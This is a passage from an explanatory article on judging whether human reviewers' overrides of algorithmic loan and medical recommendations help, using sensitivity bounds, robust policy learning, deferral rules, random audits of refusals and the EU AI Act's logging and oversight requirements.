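| Cost of a failed loan, relative to a mistaken refusal | Value of the 600 overrides to approve, in failed loans avoided | Failure rate at which overrides to refuse break even | Λ needed to allow that rate |
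|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +180 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Twice as high | −15 | 33% | 1.67 |
| Three times | −80 | 25% | 1.25 |
| Four times | −112.5 | 20% | 1 |

In the last row, overrides to refuse break even with no hidden information. A lender that gives failed loans this much weight has probably set its algorithm's cut-off too high, since the algorithm is approving many applicants the lender considers too risky. Lowering the cut-off would be more direct than relying on officers to refuse them.

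### Rules that promise to do no worse than a baseline

With a large enough log, the lender could choose differently for each kind of applicant. A policy is a rule that turns recorded features into decisions. Unobserved confounding can mislead an algorithm that learns a policy from past decisions.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use the marginal sensitivity model to guard against this. Their method works as follows:

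1. Choose a baseline policy, such as the current standard of care.
2. Set a limit on hidden influence. (They write it as Γ, but it is the Λ used here.)
3. For each candidate policy, find the largest loss relative to the baseline that the limit allows.
4. Choose the policy for which this worst-case loss is smallest.

The baseline's loss relative to itself is zero, so if it is among the candidates, the chosen policy's worst-case loss can't be above zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that the true loss can exceed the calculated worst-case loss only by a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. With enough data, the chosen policy therefore does no worse than the baseline, provided Λ is large enough to cover the real hidden influence.

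The baseline has to be a rule based on recorded features, such as "follow every recommendation". An officer's response to an unrecorded phone call doesn't qualify. The guarantee therefore covers current practice only if that means a written guideline rather than whatever officers now decide.

Hormone therapy provided a good test because researchers had studied it in both an observational study and a randomised trial. In the observational study, women who took hormones after menopause had 40–50% less heart disease, but in the trial, heart disease rose so much among women given hormones that researchers stopped that part early. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and tested the policies on 13,594 women in the trial. They scored each policy by blood pressure minus an assumed benefit from treatment, and compared it with treating nobody.

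With an assumed benefit of 0.93, the policy learned at Λ = 1.05 did 0.24 points worse than treating nobody. The policy learned at Λ = 1.2 did 0.47 points better than treating nobody, and the one learned at Λ = 1.35 did 0.08 points worse. The method was less successful with an assumed benefit of 1.43, where the policy learned at Λ = 1.28 did 0.51 points worse than treating nobody. The guarantee assumes a large sample and a correct limit, and these results show that a cautious-looking Λ doesn't ensure safety in a particular dataset.

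To help choose Λ, Kallus and Zhou suggest learning a policy at each of several values, then calculating how badly each policy could do if the true hidden influence were larger or smaller. In the hormone data, leaving out most recorded features changed the odds of treatment by no more than about a fifth. A policy learned at Λ = 1.14 limited its worst-case loss up to Λ = 1.2 and lost little performance if the hidden influence was smaller.

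Later researchers consider the method too cautious. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains that the method requires the weights to average 1 across the data but not for each kind of record. Like the early bounds on V, it therefore allows worst cases that are inconsistent with the data. In simulations by Jin and colleagues, the method stopped recommending treatment at a much lower Λ than one based on sharp bounds.

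### Leaving the choice to people

When the bounds can't justify a rule, an organisation can leave the decision to people who may know more. Jin and colleagues add this option to their method and apply it to 9,223 applicants for a US job-training programme. The policy could require an applicant to train, exclude them or let them choose. It required training only if people who now decline would benefit even in the worst case, and excluded applicants only if those who now attend would be harmed even in the best case.

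Assuming no hidden influence, the policy required 93.5% of applicants to train and excluded the rest. With a modest allowance for private information (Λ = 1.5), it let 98.5% choose for themselves because compulsion was no longer justified for them.

Letting people choose for themselves has an advantage because the data record its results, while the results of compulsion are uncertain. A method that ranks uncertain options by their worst case will therefore tend to favour leaving things as they are. That is reasonable if a mistaken change would be harmful, but it isn't evidence that people choose well.

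Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, apply similar reasoning to the division of work between people and an algorithm. Let Y be the loss from a decision and C the cost of a person's time. If both expected losses are known, their rule sends a case with record X to a person when

E[Y + C | X, person decides] < E[Y | X, algorithm decides]

The person's side of the inequality includes the benefit of anything they know that isn't recorded. When each action has its own outcome, an organisation can measure how well people did from their past decisions, but it can't be certain how well the algorithm would have done. Gao and Yin use the worst result for the algorithm that the sensitivity model allows. They give separate guarantees against a baseline policy and against people working alone, and recommend checking both.

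In the numerical example, all patients have the same record, but half have a hidden condition. Lower losses are better. Patients with the condition have a loss of −2 if treated and 0 if not. The others have a loss of 0 if treated and −1 if not. Doctors treat 80% of patients with the condition and 20% of those without it, for an average loss of −1.2.

An algorithm that treats everyone would average −1. However, the patients whom doctors treated averaged −1.6, because most of them had the condition. An analyst who ignores this would replace the doctors and get worse results. At Λ = 4, the algorithm's worst possible average is −1, so the method correctly keeps the doctors. If the analyst set Λ below 3, the algorithm's worst case would look better than −1.2 and the method would make the wrong choice. (The paper gives −4 as the algorithm's best case, but no patient's loss can be below −2. The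 sharp bound is −1.75.)

Gao and Yin also tested the method on 10,459 applications for home-equity credit, with three simulated loan officers, one of whom relied more on hidden information. Combining people and the algorithm worked best when Λ matched the simulated influence of that information. Setting Λ too high gave worse results, but they were still better than the baseline. The simulations support the routing method, but they don't measure the value of real overrides, because each case goes to either a person or the algorithm and nobody sees a recommendation and overrides it.

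The imaginary lender can use the same idea to decide which applications officers should review. Suppose again that review costs $20 an application and each extra correct decision is worth $500. Reviewing the 3,000 applications that the algorithm would refuse costs $60,000, and the overrides to approve are worth 180 × $500 = $90,000, so this review pays for itself whatever the missing outcomes are.

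Reviewing the 7,000 recommended approvals costs $140,000. The lender recovers that cost only if at least 340 of the 400 refused applicants, or 85%, would have failed. This requires Λ of at least 5.33. Unless the lender believes its officers are that well informed, it should have them review only the recommended refusals. This assumes that officers would judge those applications as they do now. The lender could instead automate only the safest and riskiest cases, as in the New York bail study.

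Some organisations can't take the final decision away from reviewers, but they can change what the algorithm recommends. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) separates the effect of a recommendation on people's decisions from the effect of those decisions on outcomes. In a study of supervised release before trial, small changes to a simple scorecard could more than halve disparities in supervision with little loss in overall results. The method assumes that people will respond to new recommendations as they did to old ones, so it suits small changes best. Its main version also assumes no unobserved confounding between decisions and outcomes, which is a strong assumption when reviewers override because of information missing from the log.

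### Why reasons for overrides aren't enough

Better records could reduce Λ's role for the lender whose officers phone employers. The table shows what different records would add. The true value of this lender's overrides is +130.

| Available information | Range for V |
|---|---|
| Present log, no assumption | −220 to +580 |
| Written reasons for overrides only | −180 to +420 |
| What officers knew about every applicant | +130 |
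| Repayment by a random 100 of the 400 refused applicants | +64 to +200 |

Only the last row includes sampling error. The two middle rows assume that no other hidden fact matters.

Many organisations ask reviewers to explain an override but not a decision to follow the recommendation. At this lender, the explanations would show that 300 of the 400 refused applicants had a warning about their employer, but not that 200 approved applicants had the same warning. An analyst who treated a missing explanation as "no warning" would find no approved applicants with a warning to compare with the 300.

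Anywhere from 0 to 300 of them could then have failed. If the other 100 refused applicants failed at the usual 20%, b would be between 20 and 320, which gives the range in the table. The 20% is only approximate, because the approved group includes the 200 people with unrecorded warnings.

Reasons for overrides are still useful for finding out what to record and for checking particular claims. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied 157,483 warnings shown to prescribers, who overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers examined the charts for 600 overrides and judged 53% appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 12% for warnings about kidney function to 92% for warnings about allergies.

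Those figures could help a hospital decide which warnings to redesign. They don't show how often prescribers followed a warning when they had an equally good reason to override it. Calling an override appropriate is also a judgement about the prescriber's reasoning, not about whether the patient did better.

### Recording what reviewers know

To adjust for a hidden fact, the lender needs to record it for both approved and refused applicants. Officers could fill in a short form before they see the algorithm's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence their answers. The form should distinguish "phoned, bad news", "phoned, no concerns" and "did not phone". An officer can't act on news they never heard, so the form records what could have affected the decision, even if some employers' problems remain unknown.

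In the phone-call example, the form would show how often approved applicants failed with and without a warning. The analyst could use these rates to calculate the correct value of V, which is +130.

The form would also show which refusals helped. Of the 300 based on a warning, 156 were right and 144 wrong, a net gain of 12 correct decisions, while the other 100 led to a net loss of 62. The lender could therefore require officers to record a warning before refusing an applicant against advice. Officers might respond by recording weaker warnings, so the lender would have to keep checking whether the recorded facts still predicted default.

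Recording facts in advance is practical for loan applications and other decisions with time for a form. It is harder in an emergency department, or when the fact is a reviewer's impression of someone's manner. Recording a fact also doesn't help much if it always leads to the same decision. If officers refuse everyone with a forged payslip, the lender will have no repayment data for those applicants, even if it records every forged payslip.

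Free-text notes are an easier source where staff already write them, as they often do in hospitals and lending. Kallus and Zhou point out that insurance claims omit much of what influences a doctor's choice, and that fuller medical records can make the assumption of no hidden influence more plausible. An analyst can search old notes for facts missing from the structured log, so the lender wouldn't have to wait for new cases.

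Reviewers may know things they don't write in their notes. They may also write more when they refuse someone, and a note written after the decision may give a justification that played no part in it. The analyst should use only text written before the decision, and check whether notes on approvals are as detailed as notes on refusals. If they aren't, free text has the same problem as reasons written only for overrides.

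### Checking a random sample of refusals

The lender could instead grant loans to a random sample of the people it refused and record how many fail. Suppose it does this for 100 of the 400, and 44 of the loans fail. The estimate of b is then 176, with a margin of error of about 34, so V lies between about +64 and +200. This establishes that the overrides as a whole helped, without assuming any limit on hidden influence. It also suggests that the overrides to refuse reduced the number of correct decisions by about 48, though they could have increased it slightly.

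The selection has to be random. If managers choose which refusals to reverse, they will probably pick the safest applicants, and the failure rate among those loans will be too low. Officers also shouldn't know in advance which refusals the lender will reverse, since they might then decide differently.

A lender may have good reasons not to grant some of these loans, such as evidence of fraud or a duty not to lend to people who can't afford to repay. It can exclude those cases and bound them separately. If it excludes 40 of the 400, their missing outcomes add 80 to the width of the interval for V, far less than the original 800.

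When an organisation can't reverse a decision, it can assess a random sample afterwards. A lender can look at refused applicants' credit reports or ask experienced officers to review the files without seeing the original decision. Both are proxies for repayment and have the weaknesses described earlier. If the officers predict that 44% of refused applicants would have failed, and are right 90% of the time, V lies between +52 and +212 before sampling error.

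Hospitals have more options than courts. They can follow up a random sample of patients whom doctors decided not to test or, if the test is safe, give it to those who consent. A court would find it hard to justify releasing a random sample of people whom a judge had decided to detain, so it has to rely on the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges.

### What the EU AI Act requires

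The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

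A European lender may therefore be unable to simply block overrides that refuse credit, even if it concludes that they do harm. It could instead require a second officer to approve them, or show officers how often their past refusals were mistaken.

Neither article requires the lender to record what officers knew in every case, or to find out what happened to applicants they refused. A log that complies with the Act could still leave the value of overrides anywhere between −220 and +580. Under Article 26, organisations using high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Many loans take longer than that to fail, so a lender that wants to evaluate its overrides should keep the records until it knows the outcomes.

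The Act's original text, adopted in 2024, applied Articles 12 and 14 to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should check which date is in force.
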